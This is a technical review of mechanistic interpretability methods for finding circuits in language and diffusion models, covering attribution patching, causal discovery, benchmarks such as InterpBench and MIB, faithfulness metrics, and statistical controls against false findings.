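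Because ACDC intervenes, an unrecorded common cause can't create a false connection. But ACDC can miss connections that are redundant. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", cutting the first head's connection changes nothing, so ACDC removes it. The second head is now necessary, so ACDC keeps its connection. If ACDC had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the first head's connection instead.

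Testing every connection separately takes many runs. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by applying attribution patching to connections, and EAP-IG improves the estimate with integrated gradients. According to Rai and colleagues, researchers then usually keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a target faithfulness, generally at least 80%.

Edge Pruning (2024) attaches an adjustable gate to every connection and trains all the gates together. It has worked on a model with 13 billion parameters. DiscoGP (2025) prunes individual weights as well as connections. But methods that learn gates need one for each candidate connection, and GPT-2 small's SAEs have 32,768 features per layer, which makes about a billion candidate connections between two adjacent layers.

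### Regression instead of intervention

Yin and colleagues' method, CircuitLasso, avoids both interventions and backward passes. It records activations on a set of prompts and predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components. Let H be a table with one row per component and one column per prompt. CircuitLasso finds the matrix of weights W that minimises

‖H − WᵀH‖² + λ‖W‖₁

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes weak weights to exactly zero. Each remaining weight W_ij is an arrow from component i to component j.

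The method forces W to be zero wherever an arrow would run against the order of computation, in which attention comes before the MLP in each layer. This rules out cycles, so the problem splits into ordinary sparse regressions (hence "lasso" in the name). Fixing the order also avoids a known weakness of NOTEARS, which can do well on artificial data just by ordering variables by their variance.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 cases from InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits. One case was indirect object identification and the other 16 were synthetic tasks. They measured error with the structural Hamming distance, which counts missed and spurious connections.

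| Method | Mean error, 17 cases | Seconds per case | Missed, synthetic cases | Spurious, synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 | 1.90 | 0.44 |
| CircuitLasso, non-linear version | 2.84 | about 60 | – | – |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 | 1.65 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 | 2.23 | 0.85 |

CircuitLasso was therefore three times as fast as EAP-IG and nearly as accurate. Yin and colleagues call the two methods comparable but don't claim that they are statistically equivalent. CircuitLasso's average error was higher than EAP-IG's in four of the 16 synthetic cases and equal in the other 12.

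The errors are also large for such small circuits. The 16 synthetic circuits have 53 connections in total, so a method that returned no connections would average 3.3 errors per case. CircuitLasso averaged 2.4 and EAP-IG 2.2. CircuitLasso found no true connections in four of the cases. On the indirect-object case, the overall averages imply about 16 errors for both CircuitLasso and EAP-IG, but only 12 for EAP. The test supports the claim about speed much better than it supports using any of these graphs as they stand.

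### What the CircuitLasso arrows mean

Yin and colleagues describe the regression as an approximation of the network's non-linear computation. They don't rely on theorems that guarantee recovery of the true graph. Those theorems require that no common cause is missing, that each variable has independent noise, and that the relations have the assumed form. They write that these conditions hold only approximately in a language model. They attribute the prediction error to the linear approximation rather than to noise, and they warn readers not to interpret the weights as exact causal effects.

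The penalty removes weak dependencies but can keep false arrows, so their description of the graph as a "conservative map" of the strongest dependencies is too generous. In the second row of the three-variable table, the unrecorded X gives Y and Z a correlation of 0.5, and a penalty small enough to keep real arrows of that strength would also keep the false arrow between Y and Z. The choice of arrow is also arbitrary when two earlier features are exact copies, because the objective is the same whichever of them gets the weight.

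Such false arrows occur in practice. Yin and colleagues applied CircuitLasso to SAE features of GPT-2 small, using 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable or not. The graph has an arrow from a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to a layer-12 feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences.

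One of their examples, "He said that himself was hungry", shows how this can happen. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so nothing it computes at "hungry" can affect what it computes at "himself". But CircuitLasso averages each feature over all the tokens in a sentence before fitting the regression, which discards the word order. This would also be a problem for the apple sentence, where the mechanism depends on which name appears at which position.

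They also flag a path from "eating" in layer 8 to "hunger" in layer 9 as backwards, since people get hungry before they eat. This seems less worrying, because a network can compute the two concepts in either order, regardless of which comes first in the world. For the same reason, a path from "hunger" to "ate" elsewhere in the graph isn't evidence that GPT-2 represents hunger as a cause of eating.

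The last arrows in the graph call for the most caution. They run from layer-12 features to the linguists' label, not to anything GPT-2 outputs, so they amount to a sparse linear probe. This probe was right on 72.8% of held-out sentences, compared with 69.1% when the penalty was strong enough to remove almost all its weights. The layer-12 features in the graph therefore explain little about acceptability.

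Two experiments tested the graph by removing parts of it. One removed features from GPT-2 itself and got results similar to those of SHIFT, a method that selects features by intervention. This is evidence about the choice of features. The other removed arrows by setting weights to zero in the regression, so it tested the regression and not GPT-2.

### One mechanism or several

Most of these methods return one graph for a whole set of prompts. EAP averages a connection's score over the prompts, and CircuitLasso fits one regression to all of them. Rai and colleagues object that this assumes the model handles every prompt the same way.

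To see what happens when it doesn't, they mixed two tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in a given box. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept the top 5% of connections, and measured faithfulness as

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the contrast answer, and "nothing" means that every component is patched.

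| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each separate circuit fails on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit correctly shows which connections matter for this set of prompts, but it is not a single mechanism, and we cannot tell this from its high faithfulness.

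Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as the number of people in an indirect-object sentence, and compared 136 pairs across three models. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one circuit did in 86, and neither did in 7.

The 7 pairs are the best evidence of separate mechanisms. As Rai and colleagues acknowledge, one-way transfer may only mean that one mechanism includes the other. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers may also add two. The 5% cut-off may also explain some failures, because two variants could use the same connections but rank them differently. Still, some of the drops are big. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

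To address this, they group the prompts first and then find a circuit for each group. They score every connection on every prompt, reduce each prompt's scores to 20 numbers, and cluster the prompts. This cleanly separated prompts from different tasks. It also put the two variants in mostly separate clusters in all 7 of the hardest pairs, but only 4 of these pairs then gave circuits that clearly covered different variants. For the other pairs, the clusters weren't consistently more informative than random groups. In the within-task tests, they also gave the algorithm the number of groups, which a researcher wouldn't normally know.

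Mixing prompts can also make a regression miss an influence. If one head raises another's output in half the prompts and lowers it by the same amount in the rest, the average slope is zero and CircuitLasso finds no arrow. Rohekar and colleagues' token graphs avoid this because each input has its own graph.

### Circuits in a diffusion model of faces

Work on image models is at an earlier stage. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (Roy, 2025) claims a "circuit-level analysis" of a purpose-built model with 262 million parameters that generates small pictures of faces. The reported ablations removed whole groups of layers. Removing the middle layers raised the model's error by 153.8%, the late decoder layers by 121.9% and the early encoder layers by 23.5%.

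These results show that the model depends more on some groups of layers than others, at least at the one noise level in the reported table. They don't identify a circuit, because Roy didn't test any connections. Part of the damage may also come from putting the network in an abnormal state.

Roy also assigns functions such as edge detection and texture analysis to individual attention heads. The main evidence is each head's attention entropy, which measures how widely its attention spreads. Entropy doesn't show what a head detects. The "edge detection" head has an entropy of 3.18 ± 0.12 and the "texture analysis" head 3.09 ± 0.18, so entropy can't distinguish the two. Roy acknowledges that testing the link between a head's specialisation and its importance would require removing heads one at a time.

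Across five training runs, the ratio of circuit complexity between real and synthetic faces was 1.01 ± 0.11, where 1 means no difference. Roy concedes that the difference isn't robust, though the paper's main claim is that the model processes the two kinds of face with fundamentally different algorithms.

### Concept graphs in Stable Diffusion

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) recovered a graph. They trained SAEs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 at three noise levels, 899 (noisiest), 500 and 100 (cleanest), and used causal discovery algorithms such as PC to connect features across levels. In one example, a feature for a cat's whole face at level 899 connects to one for the centre of the face at level 500, and then to features for the eyes and mouth at level 100.

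Diffusion models suit causal discovery better than language models in one respect. Kong and colleagues used a sampler that adds fresh noise between steps, so later features have some variation of their own. Omitted variables are still a problem, because the partly denoised image carries far more information from step to step than the recorded features do.

The paper's theoretical argument is based on "causal minimality", the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. Kong and colleagues treat a high-level concept as an effect of its parts. For example, a bicycle results from wheels, a frame and handlebars in the right arrangement. They prove that if the connections between concepts are sparse enough, and some other conditions hold, each learned feature corresponds to exactly one true concept.

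The theorem doesn't clearly apply to the experiment. It requires each concept to have few connections, but the SAEs limit how many features are active at once (ten out of 5,120). Kong and colleagues say only that this approximates the condition. They also acknowledge that assumptions about how the data arose may not be directly testable. They show that allowing too many features to be active makes the graph tangled, while allowing too few leaves out parts of the cat, so it is hard to call any one version the model's "innate" graph.

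In the theory, the arrows run from parts to wholes, but the network computes the whole face at an earlier, noisier step than the eyes. The theoretical graph describes how concepts fit together in images. We would need further evidence to show that the network's features influence one another in the same way.

Kong and colleagues changed features and then examined the picture. Steering the whole-face feature altered the entire face, while steering an eye feature altered mainly the eyes. They also switched off the most active feature at each level for 10,000 prompts. The average change in the picture, measured on a perceptual scale called LPIPS, was 0.220 at level 899, 0.020 at level 500 and 0.002 at level 100. This fits their claim that noisier steps handle broader concepts, but a change at a noisy step also has more steps left in which to spread. A better comparison would disturb random directions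 by the same amount at each level. More direct evidence is that the most active feature covered 53% of the picture at level 899 and 27% at level 100.

Removing nudity features also worked well. On a standard set of risky prompts, a detector's score fell from 17.8 to 0.25, while the quality of ordinary pictures barely changed. Kong and colleagues say their method did best on all four benchmarks, but their table shows a rival ahead on two of them. The removal results show that the features can control the picture, but this doesn't depend on the graph's arrows being right.

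None of these experiments tests an individual arrow. To test the arrow from the whole face to the centre of the face, an experimenter could change the whole-face feature at level 899, keep the later random noise the same, and measure the centre-of-face feature at level 500. If the arrow is correct, that feature should change more than features that the graph doesn't connect to the face. Testing whether the influence on the eyes passes through the centre of the face would take one more run, with the centre-of-face feature held at its original value.

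## Scoring methods against known circuits and shared benchmarks

Testing arrows one at a time can show whether a particular graph is right, but not which graph-finding method to trust. Researchers can't just mark a proposed circuit right or wrong, because nobody has a complete account of how GPT-2 small completes the apple sentence. Instead, they can test methods on small models trained to contain a circuit chosen in advance, or use ordinary models and compare the effects of patching the components that each method selects.

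### Models with a known circuit

Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the role of every head and MLP is known from the start. But compiled transformers are very unlike trained ones, since most of their weights are zero and they have no superposition.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to copy the circuits of compiled ones:

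1. They assign each head and MLP of the compiled model to one in the same layer of the new model. The new model has spare heads, which remain unassigned.
2. They patch a component of the compiled model with its value from a second input, do the same to its counterpart in the new model, and train the new model to give the same output.
3. They patch an unassigned component and penalise any change in the output.
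4. They also train the new model to give correct outputs without patching.

Earlier work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues used every step but the third. Without it, components outside the intended circuit can perform part of the calculation while the model still passes every test in step 2. When Gupta and colleagues patched these components in models trained without step 3, the outputs often changed much more than they should have.

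The collection has 86 models. Of these, 85 copy compiled programs, and one implements a simplified circuit for indirect object identification.

When the true circuit is known, an experimenter can count a method's mistakes. Suppose the true circuit has 10 connections and a method returns 12, of which 8 are correct. Its precision, the share of returned connections that are correct, is 8/12, or 67%. Its recall, the share of true connections that it found, is 8/10, or 80%. The structural Hamming distance, the error measure used to test CircuitLasso, adds the 4 spurious connections to the 2 missed ones, for a total of 6. For a method that ranks connections instead of choosing a set, AUROC is the probability that a random true connection ranks above a random false one.

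Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the models. ACDC was clearly better than a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). EAP did poorly, but EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC.

InterpBench also tested how realistic its models are. It removed the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds from its own models, compiled models and ordinarily trained models. The accuracy of the InterpBench models followed that of the ordinarily trained models more closely than the accuracy of the compiled models did.

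Good results on these models may not extend to a language model. Each model performs a single task, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves too few features for superposition to appear. Step 2 also rules out most self-repair, because patching a name mover must have the full effect that the simple circuit predicts. The backup heads that make patching misleading in GPT-2 small therefore can't do so here. The models also probably suit methods that patch, since they were trained by patching.

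### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on four ordinary language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC test. *MIB* doesn't test every model on every task. For example, GPT-2 small gets almost all the multiple-choice questions wrong, so it appears only in the indirect-object results.

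Every prompt comes with fixed contrast inputs, so that all methods are used to find the same circuit. In the indirect-object task, the main contrast replaces the repeated name with a new one, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to". This contrast can reveal the heads that detect a repeated name, but swapping the two names would hide them. A public leaderboard scores new entries on a private test set, whose indirect-object sentences use names and objects not found in the public data.

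The benchmark has two tracks. In the first, a method ranks connections or components by their importance to a task. In the second, it has to locate a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer, in the model's activations.

### Two areas under one curve

The first track uses the same ratio for faithfulness, f, as Rai and colleagues. It is 0 if the circuit does no better than a fully patched model and 1 if it matches the full model's logit difference. A single value of f depends on how large a circuit the researcher chose to keep. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and summarise the curve in two ways. If k is the share of connections kept, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) are

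CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

A high CPR and a low CMD are good. The value of f goes above 1 when the circuit gives the right answer a larger margin over the wrong one than the full model does, as might happen if the circuit leaves out the negative name movers. This raises CPR but makes CMD worse.

Here are two invented curves, measured at only three sizes:

| | f at 1% | f at 10% | f at 100% | CPR | CMD |
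|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.24 |
| Method B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.07 |

To get each area, we average the values at the two ends of an interval and multiply by its width, which is 0.09 for the first interval and 0.90 for the second. For Method A:

CPR = 0.09 × (0 + 1.4)/2 + 0.90 × (1.4 + 1)/2 = 1.14

CMD = 0.09 × (1 + 0.4)/2 + 0.90 × (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.24

Method A scores better on CPR, and Method B scores better on CMD. Method B's curve never goes above 1, so its CPR and CMD areas add up to the total width of 0.99, and either one determines the other. The two metrics can rank two methods differently only if at least one method's curve goes above 1.

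### Results for circuits

The table gives CMD for some of the methods on three combinations of model and task. The last column gives AUROC on a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained with the InterpBench procedure.

| Method | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5, indirect object | Llama-3.1, easy science | AUROC, known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
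| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP, contrast input | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

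The version of EAP-IG that interpolates between the two inputs did best on average across CPR and CMD. Its CPR on indirect object identification was 1.85 in GPT-2 small and 3.20 in Gemma-2, so its circuits often scored far above the full model.

Exact patching did worse than its approximations in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. It also measures each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of patching many at once.

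Information flow routes is the only method in the table that uses neither interventions nor gradients. It treats a connection as important if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input. It usually beat a random ranking, but its CMD was worse than random in 3 of the 11 columns of the full results.

In GPT-2 small, replacing activations with those from a contrast input worked much better than replacing them with averages (0.03 against 0.29, where lower is better). But the faithfulness test also patches with the contrast input, which favours methods that do the same, as Mueller and colleagues recognise. On the model with a known circuit, averages did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73, where higher is better). The known-circuit scores all come from one small model, on which even a random ranking scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences between them mean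 little.

### SAE features against plain neurons

The second track starts with a hypothesis about the steps a model takes. To add 17 and 25, for example, it might carry a 1. If so, some features should hold the carry. Replacing their values with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry, should then make the model answer 32 instead of 42. On most tasks, a method's score is the percentage of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

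Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions in activation space by training on these swaps. The other methods start from existing units and learn only which ones to swap. These units can be SAE features, principal components or "neurons" (here, the individual numbers in an activation vector). The baseline swaps the whole vector. The table gives scores averaged over layers.

| Units swapped | Position of the right answer, Gemma-2 | Continent of a city, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
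|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Neurons | 63 | 68 | 47 |
| Principal components | 52 | 62 | 37 |
| SAE features | 51 | 64 | 38 |
| Whole vector | 44 | 53 | 35 |

SAE features scored below neurons in all 16 comparisons that included both. The gap was often only a few points, and at each method's best layer it sometimes disappeared or reversed slightly. These results support Mueller and colleagues' conclusion that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose.

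This result comes from two public sets of SAEs, and better SAEs might score higher. The swaps also leave the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged, so any information about the variable that the SAE failed to capture stays in place and can counteract the swapped features. This is a weakness of SAEs as mediators, but a different one from picking the wrong directions. The test also gives every method an already named variable, so it doesn't measure how well SAEs help researchers find variables nobody has thought of yet, which is a common use for them.

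None of the methods found convincing evidence of a carry. The models may not use one, or they may represent it in a form that these methods can't isolate.

### The BlackboxNLP shared task

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams entered the circuit track:

- Philipp Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of three attribution methods and a learned mask. This had the highest CPR on indirect objects, at 2.43 in GPT-2 small and 1.88 in Qwen-2.5.
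- Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues resampled the prompts and dropped connections whose scores kept changing sign. Their CMD was 0.08 or less on eight of nine model-task pairs, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where EAP-IG had 0.14.
- Nicolò Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output. Their CMD for indirect objects was 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

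Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner. Some of the apparent gains over the baselines are also unreliable, because the entries were scored on the private test set, while the baseline scores printed beside them match those Mueller and colleagues reported for the public set. In GPT-2 small, for example, Nikankin and colleagues' CPR of 1.89 seems to beat EAP-IG's 1.85, but EAP-IG also scored 1.89 on the private set.

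One team entered the variable track, with two versions of DAS that pass the activations through a non-linear function. They scored 84 and 83 on the variable for a city's continent in Llama-3.1, compared with 75 for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough function can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have, so these entries would need checks like the control tasks for probes. The simpler version did about as well as the more flexible one, which makes it somewhat less likely that flexibility explains the higher scores but doesn't rule it out.

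### Matryoshka attribution

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train a ranking of components directly. At each step, their algorithm draws a random circuit size k, leaves roughly the k highest-ranked components unchanged, and mixes contrast activations into the rest. It then adjusts the ranking to increase the logit difference in favour of the original answer. A single training run produces circuits of every size.

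Their method averaged 5.6 on the benchmark's CPR leaderboard, and the runner-up averaged 1.95. CPR is f averaged over circuit sizes, so a score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. This is unsurprising because the training objective has no upper limit and doesn't penalise overshooting.

Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. Overshooting at some circuit sizes can make up for poor circuits at others. CPR also measures the area on a linear scale, so large circuits dominate the score. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25, because f must rise from around 0 to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it.

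They therefore propose another measure, compactness. It is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the original answer above the contrast answer, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. It can't exceed 1, and the logarithmic scale gives small circuits much more weight.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used CMD to score the released Matryoshka circuits built from whole components, across all twelve combinations of model and task (counting addition and subtraction separately). The values of 1 − CMD added up to 1.0, compared with 9.1 for their own JuntaLearner, which trains on sets of components. That is an average CMD of about 0.92 for Matryoshka and 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Random circuits average about 0.72 in Mueller and colleagues' results, although those circuits were built from connections. Matryoshka, which leads on one of the benchmark's two measures, may therefore do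 worse than random circuits on the other.

### Necessity, specificity and early recognition

Another problem, which neither area fixes, is that faithfulness measures what a circuit can do by itself, not how much the model depends on it. If either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary", a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, even though patching that head in the full model changes nothing.

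Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a measure of necessity, which they call kill. Let Y(S) be the average logit difference when the components in S take their values from the contrast input. Then

kill = (Y(none) − Y(circuit)) / (Y(none) − Y(all))

In the two-head example, the one-head circuit has a kill of 0. If the model needs both heads, the same circuit has a kill of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.

A circuit can also have a high kill because it contains components that the model needs for everything. A second measure, net, subtracts the average damage to other tasks:

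net = min(1, kill) − average over other tasks of max(0, kill on that task)

For example, suppose patching a circuit removes 90% of the effect on indirect objects and 50% of the effect on subject–verb agreement, and slightly improves addition. The improvement counts as zero damage, so net is 0.9 − (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.65.

Net penalizes any overlap between tasks, even though two tasks may share components. For example, the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small includes induction heads, and induction is one of the other tasks in these tests. A correct circuit may therefore lose points, and the score depends on which other tasks the experimenter includes.

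The third addition is the circuit recognition score (CRS), a way to summarise the curve of any of these measures over circuit sizes ℓⱼ:

CRS = Σ wⱼ min(1, h(ℓⱼ)) / Σ wⱼ

where h is the measure and the weights wⱼ are the spacings between sizes on a logarithmic scale. The cap at 1 removes any credit for overshooting, and the logarithmic scale gives more weight to small circuits. In the invented example, the sizes 1%, 10% and 100% are evenly spaced on this scale, so CRS is a plain average of the capped values. Method A gets (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67 and Method B gets (0.6 + 0.9 + 1)/3 = 0.83.

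On real circuits too, the choice of summary metric can change which method scores better. For subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one ranking recovered much of the behaviour with very small circuits, while another recovered nothing until the circuit included about 1% of the model, and then overshot. The second ranking scored better on CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and CMD (0.05 against 0.06, where lower is better), but the first scored better on CRS (0.76 against 0.59).

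Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared rankings of attention heads on five tasks in each of three models. The table gives the average CRS for each measure across the fifteen task-model combinations, plus the lowest CRS for net. A "signed" ranking starts with the heads that help the task, instead of those with the largest effect in either direction.

| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net | Lowest net |
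|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| JuntaLearner, default | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Exact patching of each head, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 | −0.10 |

The tuned row uses whichever settings scored best for each task and measure, so the default row is the fairer comparison.

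EAP-IG did well in Mueller and colleagues' tests but is last in this table. The table's tests rank heads instead of connections and use different measures, so the results don't contradict each other. In Qwen3-1.7B, signed EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of the five tasks, but its net was negative on three. Its top heads for different tasks overlapped more than those found by exact patching (0.28 against 0.12, where 1 means identical sets), so it often found heads that the model needs for many things.

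Training objectives also explain part of the ranking. Matryoshka attribution trains by patching everything outside the circuit, the same intervention used to measure faithfulness, while JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself, as in the kill measurement. Matryoshka had higher faithfulness in 8 of the 15 combinations, and the default JuntaLearner had higher kill in 12.

### Methods and models without a ranking

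These benchmarks mainly compare different versions of activation patching, along with ways to search for a circuit by intervention. They can help someone choose between EAP and EAP-IG, but not between patching and the other families:

| Family | Direct comparison so far |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | Exact patching, gradient approximations and learned masks, on all the benchmarks above |
| Attention weights and probes | No ranking by attention weights and no ordinary probe; information flow routes and DAS are the nearest relatives |
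| Shapley values | No entry that estimates them from coalitions of components |
| Causal discovery | ACDC and EAP, which intervene; CircuitLasso, which only observes, in separate tests on InterpBench models |

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. A probe's weight vector is a direction in activation space, so a researcher could enter it in the variable track and test whether swapping activations along it changes the answer as predicted. Shapley values rank heads, so a researcher could score them by faithfulness, kill and net, as with any other ranking.

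All these benchmarks use transformers that process text or other sequences of symbols, and none includes an image diffusion model. The studies of Stable Diffusion and its successors discussed earlier each used their own prompts and outcome measures, so we can't use their numbers to tell which method best locates the layers that make the door red. A common test would need fixed pairs of prompts, fixed starting noises and one agreed way to judge the pictures. Researchers could also try training a small diffusion model to contain a chosen circuit, though they would have to specify what each component should do at every denoising step.

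## Checking one result for chance, instability and rival explanations

A method that does well on a benchmark can still give a wrong answer about a particular model. Suppose a researcher patches every head of GPT-2 small and reports that twelve of them form the mechanism that produces the answer "Mary". Those heads might have been selected by chance, a slightly different analysis might have picked other heads, or a different explanation might fit the same measurements. It makes sense to check for these problems in that order, because there is little point in looking for rival explanations if chance explains the result. The last check is to predict the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run.

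### Comparing with an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods produce similar false findings, and recommends a direct test:

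1. Make B copies of the network with the same architecture but random weights.
2. Run the whole analysis on each copy.
3. Count the copies that score at least as well as the trained network, and compute

p = (1 + number of such copies) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this test to linear probes. In BERT, a network that encodes text, probes that predicted whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. But they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 untrained copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat the untrained copies only in the middle layers. In the language model Pythia-160M, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Probes on the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing the embeddings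 through untrained layers lowered this to about 38%. Probes on the trained network's last layers did clearly better than those on untrained layers.

Untrained networks can score well because their activations still depend on which words are in the text, and a word like "wonderful" is enough to suggest a positive review. The test therefore shows that a probe's margin over guessing exaggerates how much BERT's layers add, but it doesn't show that the layers lack information about sentiment.

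Which weights to randomise depends on the question. The Pythia test kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the later layers, which isolates the contribution of those layers. Randomising the embeddings too would test the whole network's training.

An untrained network is less useful as a control for patching because it lacks the behaviour that patching would remove. An untrained GPT-2 small gives "Mary" and "John" about the same logit, so a faithfulness ratio would divide by a number close to zero, and an untrained diffusion model doesn't draw a door. A better control for a circuit is a set of random circuits of the same size in the trained network.

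### Correcting for the number of components

Patching an attention head on one prompt measures the patch's effect on that prompt exactly. But when a researcher generalises from a sample of prompts, a head with no effect on average may seem to have one by chance.

Suppose the researcher tests each of the 144 heads at the 5% level. If none of them had an average effect, about 144 × 0.05 = 7.2 heads would still pass. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or about 99.9%. So if twelve heads pass, more than half of them could be false positives.

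The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, which keeps the risk of even one false positive below 5%. *The Dead Salmons* points out that 20 untrained copies of a network are enough to reach p < 0.05, but that is only true for a single test. Reaching 0.00035 for probes on 144 heads would require 2,879 copies. It takes far less computation to record the highest score among all heads in each copy and compare every head in the trained network with those maximums, because 19 copies are then enough.

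The Bonferroni correction is strict and can miss real effects. Researchers who can tolerate a few false positives often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false findings among those selected. For 144 heads and a 10% rate, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the first k, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.1/144. At least twelve heads would pass if the twelfth p-value were 0.008 or less.

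Any of these tests is easy to pass in a patching experiment, so the size of the effect matters more. Most heads have some effect on the output, and with enough prompts nearly all of these effects will differ significantly from zero.

Knockoff features are another control for testing many candidates. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used them to look for SAE features related to sentiment in Pythia-70M. For each of 512 highly active features, Enkhbayar generated an artificial "knockoff" that has the same correlations with the other features but is made without looking at the labels. A single regression then predicted the sentiment of 4,096 sentences from all 1,024 variables. Each feature's score is

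Wⱼ = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its knockoff|

An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of features that score below −t estimates how many irrelevant ones score above t. The procedure picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

and keeps the features that score at least t. In this case, 129 features passed.

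The method limits false positives but not misses, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. If two features carry the same information, for example, the regression may give all the weight to one of them. The 10% guarantee also requires the knockoffs to match the distribution of the real features. Enkhbayar draws them from a normal distribution, but SAE features are often exactly zero, so the true error rate could be above 10%. As with any probe, the result shows only an association with the labels.

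### Resampling and rewording the prompts

A result can be statistically significant and still depend heavily on the choice of prompts. The bootstrap is one way to check for this. From a set of 200 prompts, the researcher draws 200 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and repeats the whole analysis. After 100 rounds, the researcher can report how often the analysis selected each component.

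The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits with 12 connections each that share 8 have an index of 8/16, or 0.5.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran this kind of test on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They also reworded prompts, generated new datasets and changed the settings of EAP-IG and related methods. They measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small on indirect-object prompts and found that it varied widely between prompts. The fast approximations added further errors, and small changes in the data or settings led to very different circuits.

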